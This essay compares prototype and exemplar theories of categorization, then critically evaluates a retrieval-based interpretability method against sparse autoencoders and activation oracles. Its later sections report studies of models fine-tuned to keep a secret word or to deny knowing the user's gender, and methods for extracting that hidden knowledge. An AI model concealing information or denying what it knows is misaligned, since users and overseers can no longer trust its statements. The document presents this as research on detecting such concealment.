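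Later experiments also suggest that the layout of the categories affects which kind of representation learners form. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* describes work by Bowman and Zeithamova, who varied how closely the training items clustered around their prototypes. Learners tended to form prototype representations when the clusters were tight and exemplar representations when they were loose.

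Training people to remember particular events does not necessarily make them exemplar learners. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, 71 people learned which animals went with which scenes, and the researchers expected them to generalize from those specific memories. The prototype model fitted 41 of them best, and the exemplar model fitted 14 best. For most of the rest, neither model fitted better than chance.

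However, larger and more natural categories do not always favour prototypes. *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* used large categories of rock and a delay before the test. Both should have helped the prototype model, but the exemplar model still performed better.

### Patients with amnesia

If people classify by remembering instances, someone who cannot remember them should be unable to classify. *An ERP Analysis of Recognition and Categorization Decisions in a Prototype-Distortion Task* describes categorization under the exemplar view as little more than a form of episodic memory, the memory for particular events.

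Knowlton and Squire tested this in 1993 with patients whose amnesia impaired their memory for recent events. The patients and a group of healthy people looked at forty distortions of a single dot pattern. They learned only afterwards that the patterns belonged to a category, and then judged which new patterns also belonged to it. The patients did about as well as the healthy participants on this task, but much worse at recognizing particular dot patterns they had seen. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain has separate systems for knowledge of categories and memory of individual items.

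Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 1998 that an exemplar model with one memory system could produce the same results if the patients had lower sensitivity, so that their stored patterns were harder to tell apart. Recognizing one particular pattern requires fine distinctions that aren't needed to decide whether a pattern resembles a whole group. Nosofsky and Zaki also tested healthy people after a delay and found that their recognition suffered much more than their categorization.

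Their account does not easily explain the results from E.P., a patient whom Squire and Knowlton described in 1995. E.P. performed at chance in recognition but normally in categorization. A learner who has stored nothing that distinguishes old patterns from new ones has no exemplars for even a coarse comparison.

Palmeri and Flanery offered another explanation in 1999. They gave students an unrelated task with words, then told them that dot patterns had flashed on the screen too quickly for them to notice. No patterns had appeared, but the students still sorted the test patterns into members and non-members with accuracy well above chance. About half the patterns in such a test are variations on one prototype and the rest are random arrangements, so an attentive person can work out the category while taking the test. E.P. might have done the same, since amnesia often spares memory over a few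 seconds. The experiment does not prove that he did, but his score cannot show what he had kept from training.

The same problem affects an argument about how quickly people's judgments change near the prototype. *Categorization*, an article on animal cognition, explains the argument with a monkey that has stored many examples of eagles. No new eagle can be close to all of them, so as an eagle gets more typical, its similarity to the stored examples levels off. If the monkey has stored an average eagle instead, similarity can keep rising until the new eagle matches the average exactly.

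Suppose all the stored examples are 3 units from their prototype, and new items approach the prototype at right angles to the directions of the examples. An item t units from the prototype is then √(9 + t²) units from every example. With a sensitivity of 1, moving from 3 units away from the prototype to 2 multiplies the exemplar similarity by 1.89, but moving from 1 unit away to the prototype multiplies it by only 1.18. Each one-unit step multiplies the similarity to the prototype by 2.72.

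People become much more likely to accept a dot pattern as a category member as it nears the prototype, and Smith and Minda found that a prototype model captured this steep rise better than an exemplar model did. But Zaki and Nosofsky (2007) showed that the steepness depends partly on what people see during the test. Changing the test patterns greatly increased acceptance of certain highly distorted patterns and flattened the rise across the standard ones. They attributed both effects to learning during the test, so a steep rise need not reflect a prototype formed in training.

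### Brain imaging

Prototype and exemplar models often fit people's answers about equally well, so researchers have used brain imaging to help distinguish them. They fit each model to a person's choices, use it to calculate how similar each test item is to what the person would have stored under that model, and then look for brain activity that varies with this similarity.

In 2013, Mack, Preston and Love used brain imaging to compare the prototype and exemplar models on the 5-4 categories. According to *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, which reuses imaging data from Love's earlier work, people learned the nine training items by trial and error before entering the scanner, then classified those items and seven new ones inside it. The two models fit the behaviour similarly well, but Mack, Preston and Love found that the brain activity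 agreed better with the exemplar model.

Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova reached a different conclusion in 2020, in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*. Their categories consisted of cartoon animals built around two prototypes that shared no features. In the final test, they found brain activity that followed similarity to the prototypes, but none that followed similarity to individual exemplars. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus followed the prototype model, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model.

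The two experiments differ in the features that Smith and Minda had identified. The 5-4 categories are small and overlap, while Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova's have a clear centre. Both results could be right if people adapt what they store to the categories they are learning.

Later imaging studies disagree about which brain areas carry prototype and exemplar signals. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* reports exemplar signals but no prototype signals in the hippocampus during a task with a single category. This would fit the amnesic patients' results, since damage to the hippocampus is a common cause of amnesia, but it conflicts with the prototype signals that Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova found in the front of the hippocampus. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, found four areas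 that followed the prototype model and one that followed the exemplar model. In *Linking Subclinical Autistic Traits and Perceptual Category Learning*, activity in several visual areas rose with similarity to exemplars, but no area's activity rose with similarity to the prototype.

These methods test whether activity in an area follows a calculated measure, such as an item's similarity to the prototype or to the exemplars. These measures are related, because an item close to a prototype is usually close to many exemplars too. An area's activity could also follow similarity to the prototype without the area storing a prototype.

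### Outside the training range

Testing people on items outside the training range can show whether they have learned something, such as a rule, that applies beyond stored examples or averages of them.

In 1997, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel taught people to predict one quantity from another, using inputs from only the middle of the range, and then gave them a test that included inputs on both sides of it. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, and training covers inputs from 30 to 70. The correct answer for an input of 90 is 180, but a model that averages stored outputs, weighted by similarity, can never answer above 140, the largest output it has stored. People did go beyond the outputs they had seen, extending straight-line relationships fairly well and curved ones less accurately.

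The result rules out simple averaging of stored answers, but not storage of examples. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel's own model, EXAM, stores individual pairs and calculates a slope only when it needs one, so the learner does not have to form a rule during training. In the example, it could retrieve the pairs (69, 138) and (70, 140), find a slope of 2, and extend the line by 20 units to reach 180.

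In 1998, Erickson and Kruschke had participants classify rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a short line segment inside them. The category followed a rule based on height, with a few exceptions. The test included rectangles outside the training range whose closest training item was an exception. An exemplar model predicts that people will often give these the exception's category, but people mostly followed the rule. Erickson and Kruschke explained this with ATRIUM, a model that contains both a rule and a set of exemplars and learns when to rely on each.

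In 2007, Rodrigues and Murre published a modified exemplar model that could account for much of this rule-like behaviour. A year later, Denton, Kruschke and Erickson ran a new experiment that produced the same kind of answers. They reported that the modified model did not fit these answers, but a combination of rules and exemplars did. Experiments on rules with exceptions remain some of the best evidence that people can learn more than a collection of instances.

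### Partial exposure

Dasgupta and colleagues adapted this line of research to machine learning in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021). In their partial-exposure test, for example, a learner might see that a red triangle is a "dax" and that a blue triangle and a blue circle are not. The learner is then tested on a red circle, whose colour and shape both appeared in training but never together.

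A learner who looks for the simplest rule will call the red circle a dax, because colour alone determines the label. Counting shared features leaves a learner undecided, because the red circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a non-dax. The blue triangle makes the test informative. It shares nothing with the red circle, so it should not affect the comparison of features, but it shows that shape does not determine the label. Without it, colour and shape would predict the label equally well. With only the two triangles, both strategies would choose "dax", since the red circle shares a feature with the red triangle and none with the blue one. Dasgupta and colleagues note that people typically follow the rule.

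The psychological formulas show that a learner can answer "dax" without using a rule. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar model gives "dax" a probability of 0.45, which is close to undecided. But if the learner attends mainly to colour, so that a mismatch in shape multiplies similarity by 0.8 and a mismatch in colour by 0.05, the same model gives 0.90. A prototype model can also favour "dax". The average non-dax is blue and halfway between a triangle and a circle, so the red circle is closer to the red triangle than to this average. With equal attention and the original similarity value, the prototype model gives "dax" a probability of 0.69. An undecided learner is therefore evidence for unweighted comparison with exemplars, but one who answers "dax" might be using a rule, an average, or exemplars with well-chosen attention weights.

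Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks tended to generalize from exemplars. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), Chan and colleagues gave the test to transformers. A transformer trained on the partial-exposure examples, storing the information in its weights, followed the rule completely on the missing combination. When a transformer that had already learned to classify from a few examples received the partial-exposure examples in its input, it behaved entirely like an exemplar model. Its earlier training did not favour either strategy, since both would have solved its training tasks equally well.

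The preference for exemplars changed when the transformers were pretrained on sequences that could only be solved with rules. They then followed rules from examples in their input too. Chan and colleagues also found that language models pretrained on ordinary text showed a significant tendency to follow rules from examples in the input, which was stronger in larger models.

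## How a store of examples can imitate an abstraction

People can describe a typical bird without having any particular bird in mind. The exemplar models described so far do not explain this, because they only choose between categories. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) presented MINERVA 2, a computer model that stores only records of particular experiences but can still produce a description of the typical case, which it forms during retrieval.

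### Retrieval in MINERVA 2

Every experience leaves a trace, which is a list of features with the values +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means unknown. Seeing the same thing twice leaves two traces. To retrieve something, the model compares a probe P, which is another list of the same kind, with every trace T at once:

Sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ Pⱼ Tᵢⱼ

Aᵢ = Sᵢ³

Cⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢ Tᵢⱼ

Sᵢ is the similarity between the probe and trace i, and N is the number of features that are nonzero in the probe, the trace, or both. Sᵢ is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated trace. The trace's activation, Aᵢ, is the cube of its similarity. The last formula adds up all the traces, weighted by their activations, to give what Hintzman calls the echo.

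Cubing gives close matches most of the weight. Traces with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 have activations of 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1. Without cubing, the ratio would be 4 to 1.

Hintzman tested whether the echo could resemble a prototype that the model had never stored. Each trace had 23 features, 10 for a category's name and 13 for a pattern. He made three random prototypes and produced 3, 6 and 9 exemplars of them, reversing four pattern features in each exemplar. The memory held only these 18 exemplars. He then probed it with a name alone, leaving the pattern features at 0.

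All the exemplars of the named category match such a probe equally well, so the pattern in the echo is roughly their sum, plus interference from the other categories. A feature that is reversed in one exemplar usually has the prototype's value in most of the others, so it usually has that value in the sum too. With nine exemplars, a simple majority vote gets about 1.4 of the 13 features wrong on average, whereas each exemplar has four wrong. In the example that Hintzman prints, the echo has one wrong. Over 20 simulated learners, the echo's average correlation with the prototype was 0.62 for the category with three exemplars, 0.73 for six and 0.79 for nine.

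The model also reproduced the forgetting results that Posner and Keele had found with dot patterns. When Hintzman erased each stored feature with a probability of 75%, the model's classification accuracy fell more for the trained patterns than for the prototypes. Medin and Schaffer had argued that exemplars alone could produce this result.

One result seemed to require a stored generalization. Elio and Anderson found in 1981 that people classify a new item better when the stored members that resemble it also resemble each other. An exemplar model shouldn't predict this if it uses only each member's similarity to the new item. MINERVA 2 at first showed no reliable difference, with 70.9% correct when the members were alike and 68.2% when they were not. Hintzman then used the echo as a new probe, twice in succession, and by the third echo the figures were 72.1% and 57.0%. Repeated retrieval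 lets similar traces reinforce each other, which can bring out structure that doesn't show up in a single retrieval.

Kwantes applied MINERVA 2 to word meanings in 2005. Most models of word meaning compress a table of which words occur in which documents into one short list of numbers per word (Jones, 2018, *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*). Kwantes kept the full table and used a word's row as the probe. Suppose "doctor" occurs in documents 1 and 2, "physician" in documents 3 and 4, and "hospital" in all four. The rows for "doctor" and "physician" have a cosine similarity of 0. If the model measures similarity by cosine and cubes it, their echoes have a cosine of 0.49, because "hospital" contributes to both. If "patient" and "nurse" also occur in all four documents, the cosine rises to 0.81. Words with similar meanings can therefore have similar echoes even if they never occur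 together.

### Averaging activations

The same effect is easy to calculate for activations. Suppose that each stored activation about some concept is

vᵢ = f + eᵢ

where f is the concept's direction, with length 1, and eᵢ is noise, also of length 1. The noise stands for everything else about that token and its text. Independent random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a stored activation has a length of about √2. Its cosine with f is 1/√2, or 0.71.

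Averaging n such activations leaves f unchanged, but the noise partly cancels, and its squared length falls to 1/n. The cosine between the average and the concept direction is then

1 / √(1 + 1/n)

This is 0.87 for three activations, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. So a store can give a good estimate of a concept direction even if none of its entries is close to that direction.

The calculation assumes that all the neighbours concern the concept and that their noise is independent. If they share half of the noise's squared length, perhaps because they are all in French, the average of ten has a cosine of only 0.80, and adding more neighbours cannot raise it above 0.82. Some shared noise is hard to avoid, because the search favours neighbours that resemble the query in every respect, not just in the concept.

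### Barsalou's argument

In 1990, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that exemplar models and abstraction models can carry the same information, so people's classifications alone cannot show which kind of representation they store. MINERVA 2 supports half of this argument, since it produces prototypes from exemplars. The other half holds only if the abstraction keeps enough information to do whatever the exemplars can.

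A plain average discards too much information. The numbers 1, 2 and 9 have an average of 4, and so do 3, 4 and 5, so the average can't show which set produced it. The property-set model that Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth published in 1977 keeps much more. It counts how often every combination of features has occurred in each category. An item with three features adds to seven counts, one for each feature, one for each pair and one for all three together. The counts for complete items list the exemplars and how often each occurred, so the model loses nothing about their features. But an item with 13 features adds to 8,191 counts, and the model is hardly an alternative to storing the exemplars, since its counts already contain them all.

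Barsalou's argument also depends on how each model processes what it stores. Eich claimed in 1982 that combining experiences during retrieval, as MINERVA 2 does, has the same effect as combining them during learning. Hintzman replied that storing traces separately is more flexible, because the model can calculate each trace's activation and favour close matches.

Kelly, Mewhort and West, in *The memory tesseract*, later proved that MINERVA 2 is equivalent to a model with one composite memory. Multiplying out the cube shows how this works. If N is the same for every trace, the echo is

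Cⱼ = (1/N³) Σₖ Σₗ Σₘ Pₖ Pₗ Pₘ Mₖₗₘⱼ

Mₖₗₘⱼ = Σᵢ Tᵢₖ Tᵢₗ Tᵢₘ Tᵢⱼ

The array M does not depend on the probe, so a learner could add each experience to M as it happened, discard the trace, and later get exactly the same echoes. This supports Eich's claim even with the cube, but M takes far more storage than the traces. It has one entry for every choice of four features, or 279,841 for Hintzman's 23 features, while his 18 traces contain only 414 numbers. For activations with 3,000 dimensions, M would be about a thousand times as large as a store of 26 million activations.

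The composite memory also fixes the retrieval rule in advance. Hintzman suggests in a footnote that people might control the exponent, using 1 to generalize broadly and 5 to make sharp distinctions. A store of separate traces works with either exponent, but an array built for an exponent of 3 lacks the information required for an exponent of 5. It also cannot reproduce a search that returns only the ten nearest entries. Barsalou's equivalence therefore holds when the abstraction can be as large as necessary and the retrieval rule is known beforehand. A dictionary with a limited number of atoms meets neither condition.

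### Differences that remain

A dictionary is much smaller than a store. In their concept-discovery experiment, Balasubramanian and Feizi used one with about 131,000 atoms. Its encoder and decoder together contain about 262,000 lists of numbers, a hundredth of the 26 million in the HARP store, so it must have lost something. Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, treats selective loss as the essence of abstraction. A learner keeps what is relevant and discards the rest, which makes processing faster but is a disadvantage if a discarded detail later matters. In Jones's example, a model that stores one average per word mixes the financial and river senses of "bank" in proportion to their frequency, whereas a store keeps the uses separate. Small size is therefore evidence of compression, but a researcher still has to check whether the dictionary kept the relevant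 information.

Exemplar models discard information too. Hampton points out that they encode an item only by its position on a few chosen dimensions. Similarly, an activation store usually covers only one layer of the model's computation.

Deleting whole instances can separate the accounts, though gradual forgetting does not, as MINERVA 2's results show. If a researcher removes every text about Byzantium from a store, a search can no longer find any, but a dictionary trained before the deletion still has its Byzantium atom. This shows that the dictionary no longer depends on the instances. It does not show that the dictionary generalized from them, since an atom that had merely copied one activation would also survive. Removing an example's influence from a trained dictionary generally requires retraining, whereas a researcher who still has the example can remove it from a plain average by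 subtracting it and adjusting the count.

An average of stored activations, like an average of stored answers, cannot extrapolate beyond the strongest example. But if the researcher uses the stored activations to estimate a concept's direction, a new activation can have a much higher inner product with that direction than any stored activation does. A trained dictionary can supply the direction, but so can a calculation at query time, much as EXAM calculates a slope only when it needs one.

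Retrieval also takes more computation per query. A dictionary can process a new activation with about 131,000 inner products. HARP's index avoids comparing the query with all 26 million entries by accepting approximate matches, but Balasubramanian and Feizi allow its language model up to 25 rounds of tool use to find the concepts in one activation. That may be practical for explaining a hundred activations, but not for monitoring every token a model produces.

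### Four strengths of retrieval

The meaning of "what retrieval cannot recover" depends on what the searcher is allowed to do with the results. We distinguish four levels of retrieval strength.

The weakest searcher returns only the single nearest item. Hintzman's earlier model, MINERVA 1, worked this way. It reproduced the slower forgetting of prototypes, but it could not retrieve a prototype or any other summary that it had not explicitly stored.

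A searcher who averages several neighbours can do what MINERVA 2 does. Averaging removes what differs between them but keeps what they share, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

The searcher can use linear algebra to separate the things that neighbours share, either by subtracting one average from another or by removing a direction from the query and searching again with what remains. An activation that combines two concepts may have no close match in the store, but the searcher can find one concept, remove its direction, and then find the other. These methods work only if the store contains suitable contrasts.

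In the strongest version, a language model directs the search and can also run the studied model on new text. If the store lacks a contrast, the language model can write one. HARP can do this, and to detect a named concept it uses 25 pairs of sentences it writes itself instead of searching the store.

A version of the earlier Byzantium example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose every stored text about Byzantium is in French, so each text's activation is f₁ + f₂ plus unit noise, where f₁ is the direction for Byzantium and f₂ is the orthogonal direction for French. The table gives the cosine between f₁ and the searcher's best estimate of it, using ten activations for each average. In the right-hand column, the store has no French texts except those about Byzantium.

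| What the searcher can use | Store has other French texts | Store has no other French texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest item | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average of neighbours | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neighbours and linear algebra | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| New text run through the model | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the average activation of other French texts removes f₂. If the store has no such texts, no linear operation on it can separate f₁ from f₂, and neither could a dictionary trained on the same activations. A language model that can run the studied model could separate them by writing about Byzantium in English and running it on that text.

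Suppose a dictionary trained on other data has an atom whose cosine with f₁ is 0.85. The atom is closer to f₁ than anything the searcher could get from the nearest item or from an average. A difference of averages would be closer still, but only if the store has other French texts. Whether the dictionary has abstracted something beyond the examples therefore depends on what is in the store and how strong the retrieval method is.

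Hintzman recommended a similar approach even to psychologists who believed in stored abstractions. He argued that they should first try to explain the results without abstractions, because whatever remained unexplained would indicate what kind of abstraction to add. For example, if a dictionary does better than averaging but no better than linear algebra, its advantage over averaging probably comes from separating parts that occur together, which a researcher could also do by choosing good contrasts.

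The strongest kind of retrieval is harder to interpret, because the searcher does some of the abstracting. Hampton describes a physician who notices that several patients have headaches, night sweats and loss of appetite. They are just a group of similar cases until the physician supposes that they have a common cause. The group then becomes a type, which is more than a collection of remembered patients. A language model takes the same step when it reads ten snippets from the store, proposes that they all concern Byzantium, and writes new sentences to test the idea. It gets the concept of Byzantium from its own training rather than from the store.

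If such a searcher matches a dictionary on a task, then a store and a capable reader can replace the dictionary on that task, but the dictionary may still contain more than examples. The dictionary usually has a reader too, since language models label its atoms and interpret the labels, so a fair comparison has to give both methods equally capable readers. It also has to limit what the searcher can do, because a searcher with unlimited access to the studied model could collect a billion new activations and train a dictionary on them.

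## The case that retrieval is enough

Researchers who train dictionaries and decoders expect them to improve with more data and computation, as language models have. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that better scores would not show what the tools have learned. A trained tool might find structure that simpler methods cannot get from the same data, or it might only look up and recombine what the data contained.

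Their "lossy database" view takes the second possibility as the default. Training compresses a fixed collection of activations into a dictionary or the weights of a language model. If a subject was rare in the collection, the tool will handle that subject badly until someone retrains the tool. The natural comparison is with a lossless database, which keeps every activation with its text and leaves interpretation until someone asks a question. If the lossless database does equally well on a task, the training was unnecessary for it.

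The argument puts the burden of proof on advocates of the trained tools, much as Hintzman put it on psychologists who believed in stored abstractions. It is stronger because HARP's store is much smaller than the autoencoders' training data. But the comparison is fair only if the lossless side uses only examples and simple operations, and if the researcher uses the trained tools as well as possible.

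### How HARP works

HARP stands for Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing. Its agent is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The agent never sees the text that produced the activation. It refers to activations by name and passes the names to its tools, which can search the store, run new text through the studied model, subtract one average from another, or remove directions from an activation. To find the main concepts in an activation, it follows these steps:

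1. Search the store for about ten neighbours, with the ten most variable directions removed from the query.
2. Read the neighbours' texts and propose a theme, such as music.
3. Average the neighbours that fit the theme, subtract the average of some that do not, and scale the result to length 1. If there is no suitable contrast, use the plain average.
4. Remove this direction from the original activation.
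5. Search again with what remains. If the theme has gone, accept the concept and look for a theme among the new neighbours. If it persists, rebuild the direction from other neighbours, or replace it with three to five directions that together cover the group.

The result is a list of concepts, each with its own direction or directions, and a record of the searches, which anyone can check.

The test in step 5 is weaker than it looks. Suppose the agent builds its direction from the plain average of ten neighbours, v₁ to v₁₀. What remains of the activation, r, is at right angles to that average, so

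r·v₁ + r·v₂ + … + r·v₁₀ = 0

The ten neighbours now have an average inner product of zero with the query, whatever they had in common, and most of them will drop out of the next search. The same would happen to ten random entries if the agent had averaged those instead. The test is informative only if other texts on the same theme also drop out.

### Atoms built on demand

This procedure closely resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method of sparse coding. Matching pursuit picks the atom that has the largest inner product with what remains of the activation, recalculates the weights of all the atoms picked so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the original activation, and repeats. HARP recalculates its weights too. Its removal tool finds the values of α that minimize

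‖a − Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ‖²

where a is the original activation and the u's are the directions accepted so far.

The recalculation matters when directions overlap. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are 60° apart and the activation is u₁ + u₂. Its inner product with u₁ is 1.5, because u₂ contributes 0.5, so the first step subtracts too much of u₁. If HARP kept that weight and then fitted u₂ to the remainder, u₂ would get a weight of 0.75, leaving a remainder a quarter as long as the activation. Recalculating both weights together gives 1 and 1, with no remainder.

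Matching pursuit chooses its atoms from a fixed dictionary, whereas HARP builds each one from stored examples while it works on a single activation, so two activations about music may produce two different music directions. An SAE applies the same atoms to every activation, so a researcher can count how often one of them is active across a million texts. To do the same with HARP, a researcher would have to save a direction and reuse it. HARP also differs from matching pursuit in ignoring how much of the activation a direction accounts for, since its instructions are to judge a concept by the theme of the texts.

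### Discovering concepts

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an SAE and an activation oracle on 200 summaries of US Congressional bills (BILLS) and 200 short Wikipedia passages (WIKI). They averaged the activations over each passage's tokens and asked each method for five main concepts. GPT-5-mini scored the concepts for coverage (how much of the main content they captured together) and importance (how central each one was). It judged coverage and importance against both the passage and human-written concepts for that passage.

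HARP did best on both measures in both collections. Balasubramanian and Feizi report a gain in coverage of 1.9 and 1.6 times, apparently over the SAE and the oracle respectively. After the oracle's first answer, 24% of its concepts for BILLS and 31% for WIKI were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with less than about 10% for the other two methods.

The scoring rules give almost no credit for a concept such as "legal language" because it would fit any bill. That is reasonable if the aim is to identify a document. But the SAE's answers come from automatic labels, which are often broad, so a low score may reflect the label more than the atom it describes.

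Averaging the activations before encoding them can also make the SAE miss a concept. In the public Gemma dictionaries, a coefficient is zero unless the encoder's output for that atom reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, and the output is 10 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The output on the averaged activation is then 1, so the coefficient is zero. Encoding each token separately and averaging the coefficients would have given 1. An inner-product search avoids this problem because a stored activation's inner product with the average equals the average of its inner products with the individual activations.

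Balasubramanian and Feizi also had to change HARP's store for BILLS. Its 3,900 documents included so few legal texts that none of the neighbours captured what a bill was about. They added a small set of legal documents, none of them from BILLS, and performance recovered. They present this as an advantage of retrieval, and it is one for someone who wants to understand an activation, since extending an SAE means retraining it. The recovery is weaker evidence about what training can find, because only HARP received extra documents, and only after a first attempt had failed. It also shows how much a search depends on having close neighbours.

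### The other results

The table gives the scores on the remaining tasks. Its second column shows what HARP used to produce its answers.

| Task | What HARP used | HARP | Oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept, all negatives (AUROC) | Sentences it wrote | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a concept, hard negatives only (AUROC) | Sentences it wrote | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering (scale of 0 to 2) | Sentences it wrote | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.02 |
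| Secret word (exact or related guesses) | One search of the store | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender (accuracy) | Sentences it wrote | 94% | 91% | 72% |

### Detecting a named concept

The detection test uses *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of detecting and inducing concepts in language models. Its concepts come from the automatic labels of atoms in public Gemma dictionaries, with 500 for each layer tested. For each concept, a language model wrote positive texts that express it. The negatives are texts on unrelated subjects, plus some hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense. A detector scores each text, and the AUROC measures how well its scores separate the positives from the negatives.

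Balasubramanian and Feizi used ten of these concepts, including "references to JSON objects", at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, HARP computed a direction as a difference of averages from the 25 sentence pairs it had generated. It scored a text by the highest inner product between this direction and any token's activation. The SAE's score was the highest coefficient of the atom whose label had defined the concept. The oracle received the response's average activation and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Averaging may have put the oracle at a disadvantage when only a few tokens expressed the concept.

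This test did not use the store, so HARP's score is evidence only that a difference of averages works well on AxBench. Wu and colleagues had already found this, with their own difference of averages scoring 0.921 at the same layer over all 500 concepts.

The SAE probably scored low because its atom was chosen by automatic label. On the same benchmark, when Wu and colleagues chose atoms this way, as Balasubramanian and Feizi later did, the average AUROC at layer 31 was 0.659. When they instead used labelled examples to choose the atom that best separated positives from negatives, it rose to 0.907 with the same dictionary. Balasubramanian and Feizi call their setup an "oracle" setting for the SAE because the atom to use is given. But the test texts express the atom's label, and if that label is wrong, another atom may represent the concept better.

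The benchmark is also easy to score well on. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a classifier that only counted words, with no access to activations, scored 0.912 at this layer. Detectors can do well by responding to typical vocabulary, which is why the hard negatives matter. HARP's lead over the oracle is much larger on those, and Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. However, the ten concepts have only 48 hard negatives in total, and some have just two. If one of those two went from scoring below every positive to scoring above every positive, the concept's AUROC would fall by 0.5 and the ten-concept average by 0.05, which is half of HARP's lead.

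### Steering

A direction that detects a concept may not induce it, so the steering test adds the direction to the model's activations while the model writes. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. HARP's directions averaged 0.20 overall and the SAE's averaged 0.02. On the concept rating alone, HARP's averaged 0.78 and the SAE's 0.42.

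The tenfold gap rests on very few successes. Only one of the ten SAE atoms, the one for JSON, ever scored above zero. On AxBench's 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues found a much smaller gap at this layer, with scores of 0.158 for a difference of averages and 0.140 for the SAE. Both scores are poor compared with the 1.072 they got by asking the model to include the concept.

The strengths that Balasubramanian and Feizi tried may also have mattered. They used values from 0.4 to 60 for the SAE and from 10 to 800 for HARP, reasoning that the two kinds of direction have different natural scales. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set atoms to values between 100 and 575 in the same model. If the scales are comparable, Balasubramanian and Feizi's SAE range did not go high enough.

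Jørgensen and Hansen wrote their paper as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, had given to their own posts. For each atom, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, and labeled the atom with the tag that this share predicted best. On several of the sites, atoms labeled this way steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that scores about 0.6 on AxBench. A random sample of atoms with their automatic labels steered about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

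Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some atoms can steer the model well and that automatic labels make them hard to find. It does not show that a dictionary has a good atom for any concept a researcher names, because they kept only the fifty best pairs of atom and tag, whereas AxBench fixes the concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also needs labelled texts, which a researcher could use to calculate a difference in average activations instead.

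### Secret words

HARP does use its store in the secret-word test. The idea for the models comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues' *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned each model on conversations from a guessing game in which its secret word never appears, so the model must infer the word from the hints it learns to give. A separate language model that saw only a hint guessed the word 54.5% of the time. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not give their methods the hints.

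Each method made 200 guesses, one for each of ten prompts on each of the twenty models. HARP searched the store only once per guess. It matched or beat the oracle on several words, including "moon" and "rock", but its overall score was seven points lower than the oracle's. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the oracle's advantage on this task is "largely due to retrieval".

The result shows that retrieval alone can explain a score of 73%. It does not show that the two methods work in the same way, since similar scores can come from different processes, as Barsalou argued about human categories. The oracle's remaining lead is 14 guesses on twenty words, which is too few to say much about what else it might have learned. The scoring also suits a method that looks for themes, because a guess counts if it is closely related to the secret word. "Music" is accepted for "song", and "fire" for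 "flame". Counting only exact matches would test whether a method had found the particular word.

The SAE's result depends heavily on how a researcher reads its atoms. In a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had a small language model guess secret words from the conversation, with or without information about the most distinctive atoms. It guessed 42% of the words from the conversation alone, 62% with the atoms' labels added, and 85% with the tokens most similar to each atom's direction added instead. These figures are not directly comparable with Balasubramanian and Feizi's, since this model also saw the hints. But the 23-point difference between the two ways of reading the same atoms is about as large as HARP's lead over the SAE.

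In the earlier paper, Cywiński and colleagues looked through a dictionary of about 16,000 atoms by hand and found at least one that corresponded to each of the twenty words. The difficulty was knowing which atom to pick. A correct atom was the most active in only 12% of attempts and among the top five in 35%.

The models may make the task too easy. In their later paper, Cywiński and colleagues report that training on hints alone had biased the activations towards the secret, which made methods that read activations "unrealistically effective". They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the oracle that HARP competes with. In *Activation Oracles*, they say that the twenty models they used were trained on this kind of mixture. Balasubramanian and Feizi used public models with the same twenty words but do not describe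 the training data.

Results also depend heavily on the type of prompt. On prompts that directly demand the secret word, the oracle of Karvonen and colleagues found only 21% of the words, and the best earlier method that reads activations found 4%. A model can refuse such a demand without representing the word, so the activation may contain little to find. The 73% and 80% in the table apply to models about to give a hint.

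### The user's gender

For the gender test, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions such as how much iron the user should eat, with answers that always suited a woman or always suited a man. The models also learned to deny knowing the user's gender. HARP again did not use its store. It built a direction as it had for detection, from sentences that differed in words like "she" and "he". It then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations at words such as "I" and "my", and guessed the gender from the sign of the shift's inner product with this direction.

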